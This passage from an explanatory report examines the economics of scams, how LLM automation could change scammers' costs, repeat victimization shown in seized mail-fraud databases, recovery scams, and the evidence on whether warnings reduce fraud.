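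A buyer could therefore pay a lot for such a list and still profit. The $79 figure depends entirely on the invented 5 percent, but the Scam Empire call centers paid a similar amount, about $70, for each person who registered.

Earlier victims may be worth less than this because they have already lost money or learned to be careful. If each could pay only $500, each name would be worth about $19. If caution also reduced the share who would pay from 5 percent to 1 percent, each name would be worth about $3. That is still five times as much as a stranger's name, so scammers could have good reason to call earlier victims even if nearly all of them had become wary. But if the share fell to 0.1 percent, the same as for strangers, scammers would lose money calling them, because these victims would have less money to take than strangers.

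A good list also makes a crude message unnecessary. If 5 percent of the people on it would pay, a convincing message earns more than a crude one unless each wasted reply costs the scammer about $700 or more. Someone who fell for a clumsy email might therefore get a much more polished one next time. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

### If an LLM answers the replies

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to LLMs a few months after ChatGPT came out. In their view, the work of persuading people after they replied had limited human scammers. With an LLM, one scammer could hold hundreds or thousands of conversations at once, at any hour and in any language. They thought this was the main risk, and that people testing whether ChatGPT could write a better phishing email were missing it. In Herley's terms,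 C would fall so far that false positives would hardly matter.

If conversations cost less, scammers could afford to pursue people they now drop. A conversation is worth continuing if the chance of payment multiplied by the likely amount exceeds the remaining cost. If a victim would pay $2,000 and the rest of the conversation costs $20, the chance of success must exceed 1 percent. If the rest costs $1, the chance only has to exceed 1 in 2,000. A doubter whom a compound worker would give up on after three days could easily be that likely to pay.

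Having little money would also protect people much less if a wasted reply cost the scammer $1 instead of $20. With the convincing message from the example, the scammer has to take about $1,250 from each victim to break even at $20 per wasted reply, but only about $62 at $1. With the crude message, the amount falls from $200 to $10.

Schneier and Raghavan also expect scams to deceive new kinds of people. They argue that far more people would believe a subtle, flexible scammer than would believe a Nigerian king, and that scammers could use data from brokers to adapt the story to each person. This would increase the share of possible victims (d), in addition to making doubters cheaper to pursue. If d doubled to 0.2 percent in the example and wasted replies cost $1 each, the convincing message would earn about $315,000.

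They even see an advantage in LLMs confidently making things up, since a scammer always needs an answer. That may be true in a short exchange, but wrong details made people suspicious in the experiment by Francia and colleagues, and someone who has chatted for weeks has had many chances to notice a contradiction.

### Why replies may still be expensive

Two years later, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for an LLM instead. This contradicts the timing of Schneier and Raghavan's prediction more than its logic. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), a study of attacks on software and private data, cites an estimate that the cost of a given level of LLM performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 in three years. Even after a ninefold fall, an LLM that had cost eight times as much as a worker would be cheaper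 than the worker. The researchers judged their own attacks still too expensive to be profitable, but didn't expect that to last.

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), which describes the ViKing system, estimates that an automated scam call would cost a scammer only $0.39, most of it for the synthetic voice. In the example, the convincing message becomes the better choice at $13, which would pay for 33 of these calls. According to the study, the scammer would need more than $1.16 from each successful call to make a profit. That implies about one call in three succeeds, which is plausible for volunteers giving away information in an experiment but far too high for strangers sending money. If one call in 1,000 succeeded, the scammer would need $390 from each success to break even.

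When workers talk to doubters, they also have less time for more promising targets, whereas an LLM can talk to both at once. A compound might therefore use workers for its best prospects and an LLM for the people it would otherwise drop, even if the workers were cheaper overall. Gressel and colleagues also mention that police can raid a building full of workers much more easily than they can find software, which gives compounds a reason to automate regardless of wages.

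Scammers may still need people to take the money. Gressel and colleagues expect senior specialists to keep handling the last stage of romance-baiting scams even if LLMs take over the earlier ones. Suppose an LLM handles the early conversation for $1, but one in five of the people who never pay reaches a specialist, whose time costs $100. A reply from someone who never pays then costs $21 on average, slightly more than in the original example. The specialists would still want to know who had money and was likely to pay. LLMs could then greatly increase the number of people scammers befriend, while increasing the number they try to rob by much less.

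Some replies come from people who are trying to waste the scammer's time, a practice called scambaiting. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) examines scambaiting by AI systems. A scammer who wrongly drops a real victim loses one payment. If he continues with a baiter, he loses time and may reveal parts of his operation that investigators can then shut down. Screening more carefully helps him avoid this, but it also slows him down with real victims, some of whom may then not pay.

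An LLM doesn't remove that cost. If one wasted reply in 100 came from a baiter who got a $1,500 bank account closed, the average cost of a wasted reply would rise by $15. A crude message wouldn't deter many baiters, because they look for obvious scams, so the scammer would have to identify them during the conversation.

Automation also has a starting cost that Herley's formula leaves out. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Heiding and colleagues, estimates that its phishing system took 260 hours to develop. To recover that cost, a scammer would have to write to between 2,859 and 54,123 people, depending on how many of those who clicked went on to pay. The study found that AI was more profitable than human experts for a group of about 5,000, but at that size this can mean a smaller loss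 rather than a profit. Development would probably take much less time with today's models. Even so, a fixed cost gives scammers a reason to contact more people and little reason to be selective.

### Which predictions researchers have tested

Herley's paper is a mathematical argument that he didn't test on scammers or victims. To test it directly, researchers would have to send crude and convincing versions of the same scam to similar people and count how many paid. Ethics boards wouldn't allow them to take the money, so the evidence is indirect.

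In *It's All Over but the Crying*, Modic and Anderson (2015) surveyed 6,609 readers of a BBC website about ten types of online fraud. If implausible scams filter out doubters, as Herley argues, a larger share of the people who reply to them should lose something. Advance-fee fraud, which includes the Nigerian emails, had 39 losses for every 100 replies, compared with 22 for phishing. That fits his argument, but fake auctions had 80 losses for every 100 replies, although far more people found them plausible.

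Across all ten types, the link between plausibility and losses is weak. The five types that the fewest people found plausible had 42 losses per 100 replies, and the other five had 37. The frauds also differ in many ways besides plausibility. For example, someone who bids in a fake auction already intends to pay. Readers chose to take part in the survey and could count lost time or happiness as a loss, so these figures can't settle the question.

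There is better evidence that recognizing a scam doesn't always stop people from replying. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, 75 percent of participants identified a message as fraudulent, yet 43 percent considered contacting the sender, so at least 18 percent did both. If people behave this way with real scams, a crude message deters fewer doubters than Herley assumed. However, considering a reply in a study takes no effort, and many of these people might never have written to a real scammer.

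Asking for a little money early may be a better filter. The University of Plymouth's *Mass marketing scams* describes a study in which almost half the participants were interested in responding to a prize offer, but nearly a quarter were interested when they had to pay a fee of $5 to $100. The $250 first deposit in the Scam Empire call centers would have had a similar effect, and the scammers kept the money.

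Herley's argument also implies that scammers put more effort into people who seem likely to pay. Robinson and Edwards (2024), in *Fraudsters target the elderly*, tested this on 296 real email scammers. Their software answered them automatically in the style of one of four invented people. "Doris" was a kind, elderly widow who was bad with technology. The others were a naive youth, a rude middle-aged man and a business professional. The scammers engaged significantly more with Doris than with a control.

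The experiment is valuable because it measured what scammers did and didn't rely on victims' reports. It can't show that Doris's age attracted them, since she was also friendly, female and widowed, and asked for help with her finances. A person who asks questions gives a scammer more reasons to write back. The scammers also sent their first emails before they knew anything about her, so the result concerns whom they pursue and doesn't show that they contact older women more often.

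Schneier and Raghavan's prediction about AI remains largely untested. Compound workers kept screening people after starting to use ChatGPT, but the workers pasted the replies themselves, so a doubter still took up their time. A test would need records from an operation in which an LLM handled the conversations alone.

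## Whether people who have paid once are defrauded again

A list of earlier victims is worth a lot to a scammer if many of the people on it will pay again. In the records of four American mail frauds, 62 percent of victims paid more than once. In other sources, the share of repeat victims ranges from 3 percent to more than half, mainly because they count different things. The reason people pay again is much harder to determine. They may always have been easier to persuade, or scammers may contact them more often once they have paid.

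### The records of four mail frauds

The best data on repeat victimization come from scammers' own customer databases. The US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes committed by mail, seized them from four operations. Two sold psychic readings under the names Maria Duval and Maria Rochefort, and the other two, Fennel-Kern and Data Matrix, sent false sweepstakes and lottery prizes. All four used the kind of software that ordinary businesses use to track customers, so they recorded who paid, when and how much.

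Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023), in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, combined the databases and found 1,383,755 Americans who had sent 11,870,085 payments between 1999 and 2018, worth $347 million. Two-thirds of them had paid the Duval operation. (The Justice Department counts more victims of that operation, perhaps because the researchers merged duplicate records and left out people who had sent no money.)

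These records don't rely on victims remembering or admitting a fraud, but the researchers had to work out which payments came from the same person. This was difficult because the scammers had misspelled names and sometimes swapped first and last names. The researchers matched some pairs of records by hand and used them to train software that matched the rest. In the samples they checked, the software had rarely confused two people or missed a match. However, the researchers accepted matches between married couples, so some "repeat victims" may be a husband and wife who each paid once.

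A larger problem is that the researchers couldn't identify who made 2.8 million payments, totaling $49 million, to Data Matrix. Some of these payments probably came from people already in the data, so the true number of payments per person may be higher.

### How often people paid

Sixty-two percent of the victims paid more than once, including 15 percent who paid twice and 9 percent who paid three times. The other 38 percent paid once. On average, victims made nine payments and lost $251 in total. In *Using scammers' data to estimate the impact* (2024), Langton, DeLiema and colleagues call people who paid more than 20 times "chronic victims". This group made up 8.8 percent of the victims but accounted for 62 percent of the money, while people who paid once accounted for only 3 percent.

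Chronic victims lost $1,771 each over an average of 59 payments. That is about $30 per payment, almost the same as the average for all victims, so they lost more because they paid more often. Sweepstakes victims sent $24 the first time and about $25 after their twentieth payment. In the psychic frauds, the average rose from $20 to $32 with the second payment, then rose only gradually to $37. In an early analysis, *Older Victims of Mass Marketing Scams*, DeLiema and Langton (2021) found that the 10,000 most frequent payers had responded between 82 and 562 times each. At $30 each, 562 payments would total nearly $17,000.

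The investment scams that ruined Steve Beauchamp and Judy Skene also began with a small deposit, but the later payments were far larger. A person who sends a psychic $30 can afford to do it again next month, but usually can't pay again after emptying a retirement account. The 62 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many victims of large investment scams will lose money to another one.

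Most people who paid repeatedly paid only one of the four operations. Eighty-one percent of all victims appear in only one database, and the other 19 percent paid at least two operations. The 43 percent who paid one operation several times make up more than two-thirds of the repeat victims. They may also have paid other frauds that the inspectors didn't investigate, but the repeat victims in these records had usually answered another letter from the same psychic or sweepstakes. Many may never have realized that the first letter was a fraud.

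### Age and the next payment

The psychics asked for dates of birth, supposedly to give more accurate readings, so the researchers know the ages of 960,295 victims. In *Fraud victimization across the lifespan*, DeLiema, Langton and colleagues (2024) found that, compared with people in their 50s, people in their 70s and 80s were 9 percent more likely to pay again and those aged 18 to 29 were 24 percent less likely.

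The researchers used a survival model, a statistical method for studying how long it takes until something happens, in this case the next payment. An earlier summary, *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud* (2023), explains that the model takes into account how many payments each person had already made. It compares people who have paid three times by how soon they pay a fourth time, and does the same at every other step, so a 75-year-old who has paid 50 times isn't compared with a 25-year-old who has just paid for the first time. People who hadn't paid again when the records ended are counted as having gone at least that long without paying.

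If 100 out of every 1,000 victims in their 50s made their next payment in a given month, about 109 out of 1,000 in their 70s and 76 out of 1,000 in their 20s would do the same. The difference between people in their 50s and 70s is small for any one payment but grows over many. Someone with an 85 percent chance of paying again each time makes 6.7 payments on average. A rate 9 percent higher would raise that chance to about 87 percent and the average to nearly 8 payments. This helps explain why people in their 80s made up only 15 percent of the victims but sent 27 percent of the payments and 30 percent of the money.

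Compared with victims in their 50s, those in their 60s and 70s were more likely to pay more than one type of scam, but those aged 80 and over were less likely to.

The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers' Own Records* (2025) calls it a "definitive conclusion" that older victims suffered more incidents and lost more. That seems fair for these four frauds, but it doesn't show that older people were easier to deceive, because the databases record payments and not the letters that prompted them. If the psychics had sent people in their 70s 9 percent more letters than people in their 50s, that alone could explain the difference.

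### Two explanations for repeat victimization

Criminologists have two main explanations for why crime victims are more likely than other people to be victimized again. One is that some people have lasting traits or habits that attract offenders or make a crime easier. The other is that the first crime itself raises the risk. Tseloni and Pease (2003), in *Repeat Personal Victimization*, call these "flags" and "boosts", since the first crime either flags an existing risk or boosts it.

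Someone who opens every letter and enters every sweepstakes would be at risk of fraud before paying anyone. Paying once could also raise the risk, because the scammer now knows that this person pays and may sell their name on a victim list. The victim may also be desperate to win back the lost money or may want to believe that the first payment was sensible.

Tseloni and Pease used a US crime survey that interviewed the same people several times. Lasting differences between people and households explained part of the repeat victimization. An earlier crime still predicted a later one after they allowed for those differences, so they concluded that being a victim also raised the risk somewhat, an effect known as a boost. But the survey didn't ask about fraud, where the victim's cooperation and the trade in victims' names may make the boost stronger.

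Research on fraud itself is less conclusive. Titus and Gover, in *Personal Fraud: The Victims and the Scams*, reviewed mostly American surveys from the 1990s and thought that both explanations contributed, but they could cite no direct data. In one of those surveys, neither age nor background predicted whether people would fall for a fraud attempt, and the main factor in whether they were defrauded was whether anyone had tried. Snyder and Golladay, in *It Happened Again*, compared single and repeat victims in a later US fraud survey. They found some support for the idea that being defrauded once raises the risk of being defrauded again, and less for the idea that lasting traits explain repeat fraud.

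The mail-fraud records fit both explanations. Sixty-two percent of the people who paid once paid again, and 76 percent of those paid a third time. The share kept rising, as it would if each payment made the next more likely. But it would also rise if each person's chance of paying again stayed the same and some people simply had a higher chance than others. Suppose that 35 percent of victims have a 20 percent chance of paying again after each payment, and the other 65 percent have an 85 percent chance. Most of the first group soon stop paying, so the people who remain are mostly those who were always likely to pay.

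| | In the databases | In the example, where nobody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a second time after the first | 62% | 62% |
| Paid a third time after the second | 76% | 78% |
| Paid a fourth time after the third | 81% | 83% |
| Paid a fifth time after the fourth | 84% | 85% |

The example contains no boost at all, yet it almost reproduces the real figures. A boost could produce them just as easily.

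The time between payments is ambiguous for the same reason. On average, the second payment came 201 days after the first, while people who had already paid more than 20 times waited only 20 days between payments. Victims may not have sped up as much as these averages suggest, because the 201-day average includes everyone who paid at least twice, while the 20-day average includes only chronic victims. A person who paid every 201 days would need 11 years to reach a twenty-first payment, so slow payers hardly appear in the 20-day average. To measure how much people sped up, researchers would have to compare the early and late payments of the same chronic victims.

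### The missing record of letters

Even if a victim really did pay more often over time, the databases wouldn't show whether she was answering a larger share of the scammers' letters or receiving more of them. Suppose a database shows a woman paying every 201 days at first and every 20 days later. She may have received a letter every 20 days throughout and gone from answering one in ten to answering all of them. Or she may have always answered one in three, while the scammers went from writing every 67 days to writing about once a week.

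Scammers probably wrote more often to people who had paid. Patrice Runner's Duval operation, for example, sent dozens more letters to anyone who paid once. Sweepstakes victims paid every 36 days on average and psychic victims every 94 days, but Langton and colleagues note that this difference may simply reflect how often each operation sent letters. This evidence doesn't show how much of the increase in payments came from the extra letters.

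To separate the explanations, researchers would need a record of every letter each person received, and which ones they answered, before and after their first payment. If people were sent more letters but answered the same share of them, the scammers' targeting would explain the extra payments. If they answered a larger share, the first payment had probably changed them. If they had answered an unusually large share from the start, a lasting trait would be the best explanation. The scammers must have had some record of their mailings, but the databases the researchers analyzed don't include one.

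Payments that never reach the scammer could also help explain why people pay again. Postal inspectors stop some of these envelopes and later return them, so the scammer may never learn that the sender was willing to pay. If first-time payers whose envelopes got through paid again much more often than those whose envelopes inspectors stopped, the scammers' use of the names would be a likely reason.

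Langton and colleagues came close to such a test in 2023. Inspectors intercepted payments that households had mailed, then watched for new ones for four months. Among the 766 households that received no warning, 8 of the 90 with only one known payment paid again (9 percent), compared with 211 of the 676 with several (31 percent). The single payments had been stopped before reaching a scammer, while most of the households with several payments were already in the seized databases. The difference is consistent with victim lists increasing repeat payments, but people who had paid several times may also have been more willing to pay from the start. Both rates are probably too low because the inspectors saw only mail to addresses they were watching.

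Surveys have looked for lasting traits directly. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues surveyed 934 people at addresses from which inspectors had intercepted payments for *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (2024). People who reported more frequent fraud were more likely to be lonely, to have little money for emergencies and to be willing to take financial risks. They also more often had habits that expose people to scams, such as entering sweepstakes or answering calls from unknown numbers. Seeing friends and family more often made no difference.

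Some of these may be results of fraud, since a person who keeps sending money to scammers will have less left for emergencies and may fall out with relatives over it. A survey conducted once can't show which came first. In the databases, victims in poorer neighborhoods were less likely to pay repeatedly, which complicates the finding about money. Both findings could be true, because someone can be short of cash in a comfortable neighborhood, and a person with no money can't keep paying.

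### Repeat victims in police reports and surveys

Police reports show far fewer repeat victims than the scammers' databases. In *Patterns of online repeat victimisation and implications for crime prevention*, Correia linked 10,001 reports of fraud and computer crime that individuals made in three Welsh police areas between 2014 and 2016. About 3 percent of the fraud victims had reported more than one fraud, and their reports made up 7 percent of the total.

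Much of the difference comes from counting rules. British police often record several payments to the same fraudster as one crime. Under that rule, someone who paid Maria Duval 59 times would count as the victim of one crime, and at most 19 percent of the people in the American databases would count as repeat victims.

Police records miss most of the remaining repeat victims because few frauds are reported. Victims in England and Wales report about 8 percent of frauds to the police, according to survey estimates that Correia cites. If every victim had suffered two frauds and decided separately whether to report each one, only about 4 percent of the people in police records would appear more than once. In reality, someone who has reported one fraud may be more likely to report the next, or less likely if they learned that reporting rarely helps. Either way, repeat victimization could be common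 even if only 3 percent of people in the records appear more than once.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which includes unreported frauds, found that 12 percent of fraud victims had suffered more than one fraud in the year to March 2020. A one-year count can miss repeat frauds, because the average gap between the first two payments in the American databases was more than half a year. Correia also cites a British study in which 26 percent of fraud victims were repeat victims over their lifetime.

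The most recent figure is much higher. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a group of companies and public bodies that work against scams, surveyed 3,110 American adults. Its *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026) reports that 9 percent had lost money or data in the past year, and that more than half of these victims had experienced "repeat scams". The 9 percent is about 280 people, enough for a rough estimate. But GASA's summary doesn't define a repeat scam, which could mean a second loss or only a second encounter. A second encounter would not be unusual, since 82 percent of all respondents had encountered a scam that year.

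| Source | Period | What counts as a repeat | Repeat victims as a share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-fraud databases | Up to 19 years | Another payment, even to the same operation | 62% |
| Mail-fraud databases | Up to 19 years | A payment to another of the four operations | 19% |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | 1 year | Another fraud | 12% |
| Welsh police reports | 2 years | Another reported fraud | 3% |
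| GASA survey | Unclear | "Repeat scams" | More than half |

Victims' answers to surveys can also be incomplete. Inspectors had intercepted a payment from every address in the survey of 934 people, but 34.6 percent of respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Some may have forgotten or been ashamed, and others may have believed they had entered a real sweepstakes. But some of the payments were more than a year old by the time of the survey, so the people who sent them may have answered correctly. The researchers also didn't know the victims' names and addressed the survey to "Postal Customer", so in some homes a different person may have filled it in.

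*Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (2024), which describes the same survey, notes that older victims are less likely than younger ones to disclose a fraud. If so, surveys will understate repeat victimization most among older people, the group with the most repeat victimization in the databases.

### Recovery scams

Recovery scams are the clearest example of a boost, because they depend on the victim having already lost money. The FBI describes them as a further danger for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. The scammers pose as law firms or government officials.

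The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about recovery scams, in which victims pay a fee to get lost money back, with losses of $1.4 billion, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. The average was about $133,000 per complaint, compared with $118,500 for investment fraud that year, so many people probably included their losses from the original scam. If each had lost $118,500 and then paid a recovery scammer 10 percent of that, the fees would total about $124 million, less than a tenth of the reported figure. Some people do lose far more to the second scammer, as Sean Evans alleges he did in a lawsuit against Meta.

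The FBI received about one complaint about a recovery scam for every seven about investment fraud. The share of investment victims who pay a recovery scammer could be higher or lower, because some people who complain about a recovery scam may have recognized it and paid nothing, while some victims of both frauds may describe them in a single complaint or be too embarrassed to report the second.

Qurium found in the Scam Empire files that the recovery department of A.K. Group, the smaller of the two call-center groups, had received data on people whom other call centers had already defrauded. Its callers posed as financial regulators and said the authorities had confiscated the victim's money from criminals and could release it after one more deposit. They also posed as lawyers and asked for 10 percent of the money in advance.

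Qurium had the impression that the department had little success, because victims had no money left and had become more suspicious. Qurium doesn't give a success rate, but the explanation makes sense, since the business's agents had already pushed people to borrow from friends and sell property.

Call centers transferred data to one another, and agents called the people in it because they had lost money before. This is better evidence of deliberate repeat targeting than anything in the mail-fraud databases. It also shows that heavy targeting can produce few new losses.

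Qurium found that some people who registered on the fake investment platforms told the agent they had been scammed before but wanted to try again with a serious company. They had answered an advertisement, so no scammer needed to find them on a list or know about their earlier loss. Advertising software may still have shown them more such ads because they had clicked on one before.

### Victims of AI-enabled scams

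None of these sources gives a rate of repeat victimization for AI-enabled scams. The mail-fraud databases end in 2018, before voice cloning became cheap, and the Welsh police reports are even older. GASA's summary doesn't separate scams that involved AI from the rest. The FBI doesn't publish how many of its AI-related complaints came from people who had complained before.

Scammers returned to Massimo Moratti and to Anne, the victim of the false Brad Pitt, but individual cases can't show how often this happens, because reporters might not mention that a victim was never contacted again.

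A single rate might not mean much, because how often victims are defrauded again probably depends more on the type of scam than on whether AI was involved. A distress scam is usually over within hours, while a fake investment can go on for months. The rate would also depend on what counts as a repeat. Deborah Del Mastro and Judy Skene would both be repeat victims if researchers counted every payment, as they did with the mail frauds, but as far as the published accounts show, neither would be if they counted only separate scams.

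Scammers who use cloned voices or deepfakes may also have fewer chances to defraud the same person in the same way. A caller who has told a mother that he kidnapped her daughter probably can't use that story on her again, but he could sell her number to someone with a different one. The FBI could begin to measure repeat losses by linking each person's complaints and counting how many people who mentioned AI later reported another loss.

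## Whether a past scam or a warning makes people harder to deceive

The recovery callers in the Scam Empire files seem to have had little success, partly because their targets had become more suspicious. If that is typical, people can learn from one scam to resist the next, and a warning from the police or a bank might have the same effect without the financial loss. Researchers know much more about warnings, because they can randomly assign people to receive a warning but not to lose money.

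### What a past scam can teach

Someone who has encountered a scam may have recognized it and hung up, talked to the scammer for a while and backed out, or paid. People who hang up at once probably learn little, because they already knew enough to recognize the scam. Those who back out later have seen how the scam works without losing money, although the scammer has learned that they answer the phone.

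People who paid have the strongest reason to be careful, but only if they know it was a fraud. Many people who sent Maria Duval money month after month may never have found out. Losing money doesn't always make people feel vulnerable, either. The study *Psychosocial characteristics of victims of special fraud among Japanese older adults* notes that people tend to be highly confident that they won't fall victim to fraud, even after they have.

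Victims can also learn too narrow a lesson from a scam. Someone who lost money on a fake trading platform may avoid trading platforms but still trust a lawyer who offers to get the money back.

### People who noticed and people who paid

The survey of people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau (BBB) compared those who lost money with those who didn't. It found that knowing about scams beforehand can make people less susceptible, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Who Gets Scammed, Who Doesn't?* (2019). Social isolation and low financial literacy were associated with engaging with scammers and losing money. More than half of the respondents had learned about scams from news stories, and 41 percent by word of mouth (BBB, 2019).

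Other comparisons also link knowledge of fraud to avoiding it. The Japanese study cites earlier research in which people who had spotted a scam themselves were more likely than victims to say that they knew the tactics well, always consulted someone and had already taken precautions. The Dutch work *Fraud studies into victimization and prevention* identifies a lack of knowledge about fraud as one of the main predictors of victimization, along with self-control, immigration background and internet use.

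People in such surveys describe their knowledge after the event, when having seen through the scam or lost money to it may affect how well informed they feel they were. A simulated scam avoids part of this problem because researchers can see what people do. Researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" for *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* and contacted older people by letter, email and phone about unusual activity on their Social Security and Medicare files. More than 16 percent fell for it, according to HealthDay's *Experiment Shows Many Seniors Falling Prey to 'Impostor Scams'* (2023), and knowledge of scammers' tactics seemed to make a difference.

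That is better evidence, since everyone faced the same scam, but cautious people may both read more about fraud and hang up more often. Differences in caution can make it look as if people have learned when they haven't. If half of 1,000 people are cautious and pay 2 percent of the time, and the other half are trusting and pay 20 percent of the time, a first scam produces 110 victims, most of them trusting. If nobody learns anything, about 18 percent of those victims pay in a second scam, compared with 10 percent of the people who didn't pay in the first.

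Differences in how cautious people are can also hide real learning. If paying had made each victim half as likely to pay again, about 9 percent of the earlier victims would pay the second time. That is almost the same rate as among people who had never lost anything, so a researcher might conclude that the victims had learned nothing from the first scam.

*Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7 percent of scam victims already knew about the scammers' method. That figure alone doesn't show whether knowing about the method protects people, because we also need to know how many people in the general public knew about it. If 90 percent did, those who knew were only about a quarter as likely to become victims as those who didn't, but if 71 percent did, knowing made almost no difference.

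### Warnings by telephone

Experiments avoid the problem of caution by choosing at random who gets a warning. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes an early experiment from 2003 by the foundation of AARP, an American organization for older people. Volunteers reached 119 people listed on call sheets the FBI had seized from fraudsters. They warned some about telemarketing fraud and asked the others about television shows. Within five days, another caller tried a fraudulent sales pitch on both groups, and those who had heard the warning were significantly less susceptible.

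Scheibe and colleagues did something similar in 2014 with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Older volunteers warned some about the scam that the researchers would later imitate, warned others about a different scam, and asked the rest about television. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant told each person that they qualified for a federal grant and that, for a fee of $279, his company would help them apply. To accept, they only had to agree to receive a package with information and an invoice.

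Both warnings made people less likely to accept without reservation, according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*. The warning about the same scam led more people to refuse outright, but it worked only at two weeks. The warning about a different scam still worked at four weeks, but it increased "skeptical acceptance" rather than outright refusal, meaning that people expressed doubts but agreed to the package anyway. That answer would still help a real scammer, who could call again about the invoice.

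Everyone in the experiment had fallen for a scam before, and a phone call could still make them more careful, so being scammed had not made them as careful as they could be. The experiment doesn't show whether being scammed had made them more careful at all, because it didn't include people who had never been victims.

### How quickly the lesson fades

*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a short lesson about investment fraud on a cross-section of American adults. In May 2019, 1,976 people completed the first survey. A third watched a three-minute video about five tactics of investment fraudsters, such as promising enormous returns or claiming the offer is about to end. Another third read the same information, and the rest got no lesson. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they would be to invest in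 two fraudulent offers and a genuine one.

Three months later, the researchers sent half of the people who had received a lesson the version they hadn't seen, as a reminder. They surveyed everyone again after six months.

| Average willingness to invest (1–10) | Fraudulent offers | Genuine offers |
|---|---|---|
| Right away, no lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Right away, after the text | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Right away, after the video | 3.2 | 4.8 |
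| Six months later, no lesson | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Six months later, one lesson | 5.6–5.7 | 4.5–4.8 |
| Six months later, lesson and reminder | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The lesson cut interest in the fraudulent offers by about 40 percent at first. Six months later, the effect had vanished among people who got no reminder. Among those who got one, interest was still about 10 percent lower than among people who had no lesson.

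Burke and colleagues conclude that the effects last if people get a reminder. But their experiment can't separate repetition from timing, because people who got a reminder were tested three months after their latest lesson and the others six months after theirs. A single lesson might also have still had some effect after three months. Nobody in the study had to invest any money, and people who had just watched a video about fraud could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for, so the later results are more informative than the first ones.

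At six months, even the people who got a reminder rated the fraudulent offers above the genuine ones. The reminder did almost nothing for the third of participants who scored lowest on tests of cognitive ability. Those in this group who had only read the text were slightly less worried about losing money six months later than people who had no lesson.

The effects of other training and warnings have worn off even faster. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), by a committee of officials, researchers and companies, describes a security training whose benefits disappeared within a month. In another study, people who had received a leaflet about technical support scams did no better against a staged scam two weeks later.

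Practice at spotting scams may work better than reading about them. In a study by Robb and Wendel, more than 1,000 people took one of four short online trainings. One group judged whether emails were genuine or fraudulent and learned after each one whether they were right. The training took less than five minutes, and days later the group was significantly better at recognizing a scam, according to the Center for Retirement Research's *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*. Reading advice or the US Social Security Administration's existing warnings didn't help. The successful training resembles encountering a scam without losing money, so it is perhaps the best evidence that people can learn from such encounters. But the trainees found out immediately which emails were fake, and someone who ignores a real scam may never learn that it was one.

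### Remembering a warning under pressure

Most of these participants were calm and could give the offer their full attention. Daiku and colleagues tested what happens when people are distracted. They told some of their 162 participants that white letters on a black background make readers gullible, an invented trick called the "black background effect". Later everyone saw an advertisement for bottled water in white letters on black. Half read it carefully, while the others had to solve arithmetic problems at the same time.

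The warning led careful readers to rate the advertisement as more manipulative, 5.0 rather than 4.2 on a seven-point scale, and made them less interested in buying. It made almost no difference to distracted readers. When the researchers later showed a list of terms to the people they had warned, 96 percent recognized the trick's name. Those who were busy with sums remembered the warning but didn't apply it.

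Arithmetic is less distracting than a daughter's sobbing, and a real scammer keeps the victim distracted. Deborah Del Mastro's caller kept her on the phone for hours. In a study that the FTC review cites, people who paid scammers with gift cards had seen signs in the shops warning about scams, but the scammers had coached them to ignore them.

A second person who isn't under the same pressure may remember the warning instead. When Jennifer DeStefano believed someone had kidnapped her daughter, the emergency dispatcher recognized the call as a common hoax. But the second person may also become frightened, as Del Mastro's husband did before sending $1,700.

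None of these experiments tested a warning against a cloned voice. Some of the lessons from them should still apply, because a parent who knows the story about a car crash and bail money can recognize it whoever seems to be speaking. One fake email in Robb and Wendel's training came from socialsecurity.org instead of the agency's real ssa.gov, and a reader could still spot that if an LLM had improved the grammar. But people who learned from older scams to look for spelling mistakes or a robotic voice may take fluent writing or a natural voice as a sign that a message is genuine.

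The German phishing experiment used AI-written emails, but the university had warned all its staff a week earlier, so the results can't show how many more people would have clicked without the warning.

### A bank's message to its customers

In September 2020, the Danish bank Spar Nord sent clients over 40 a short message through its online banking portal, warning them about callers who posed as the bank, the police or the tax authorities and asked for login details. Jensen and colleagues compared the bank's 247 known fraud victims from the six months before and after the message with 1,200 other clients, and found no significant effect of the warning.

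After the message, the share of victims rose more among older clients than among younger ones. Callers may have targeted older people more in those months, so the researchers also compared clients just above and just below 40, whom a scammer would have little reason to treat differently. That comparison also showed no benefit from the message. With only 247 victims, the study could have missed a small effect, and many clients may never have read the message.

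One of the bank's fraud specialists also saw a problem with the police and banks telling people not to trust callers from the police or a bank. Someone who believes that message has a reason to doubt the next warning too.

### Letters to known victims

The strongest test of a warning used real payments to scammers. Postal inspectors had intercepted the payments, and Langton and colleagues, in a study the Justice Department funded, randomly assigned the households that sent them to three groups. The first got their envelope back with a "Return to Sender" sticker and no explanation. The second also got a letter from the inspectors that explained what had happened and how to recognize a scam. The third got that letter and further mailings that invited them to become "Fraud Fighters", including a newspaper with other victims' stories. The inspectors then spent four months watching for new payments.

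| Group | Households | Paid again |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 766 | 28.6% |
| One letter | 763 | 26.2% |
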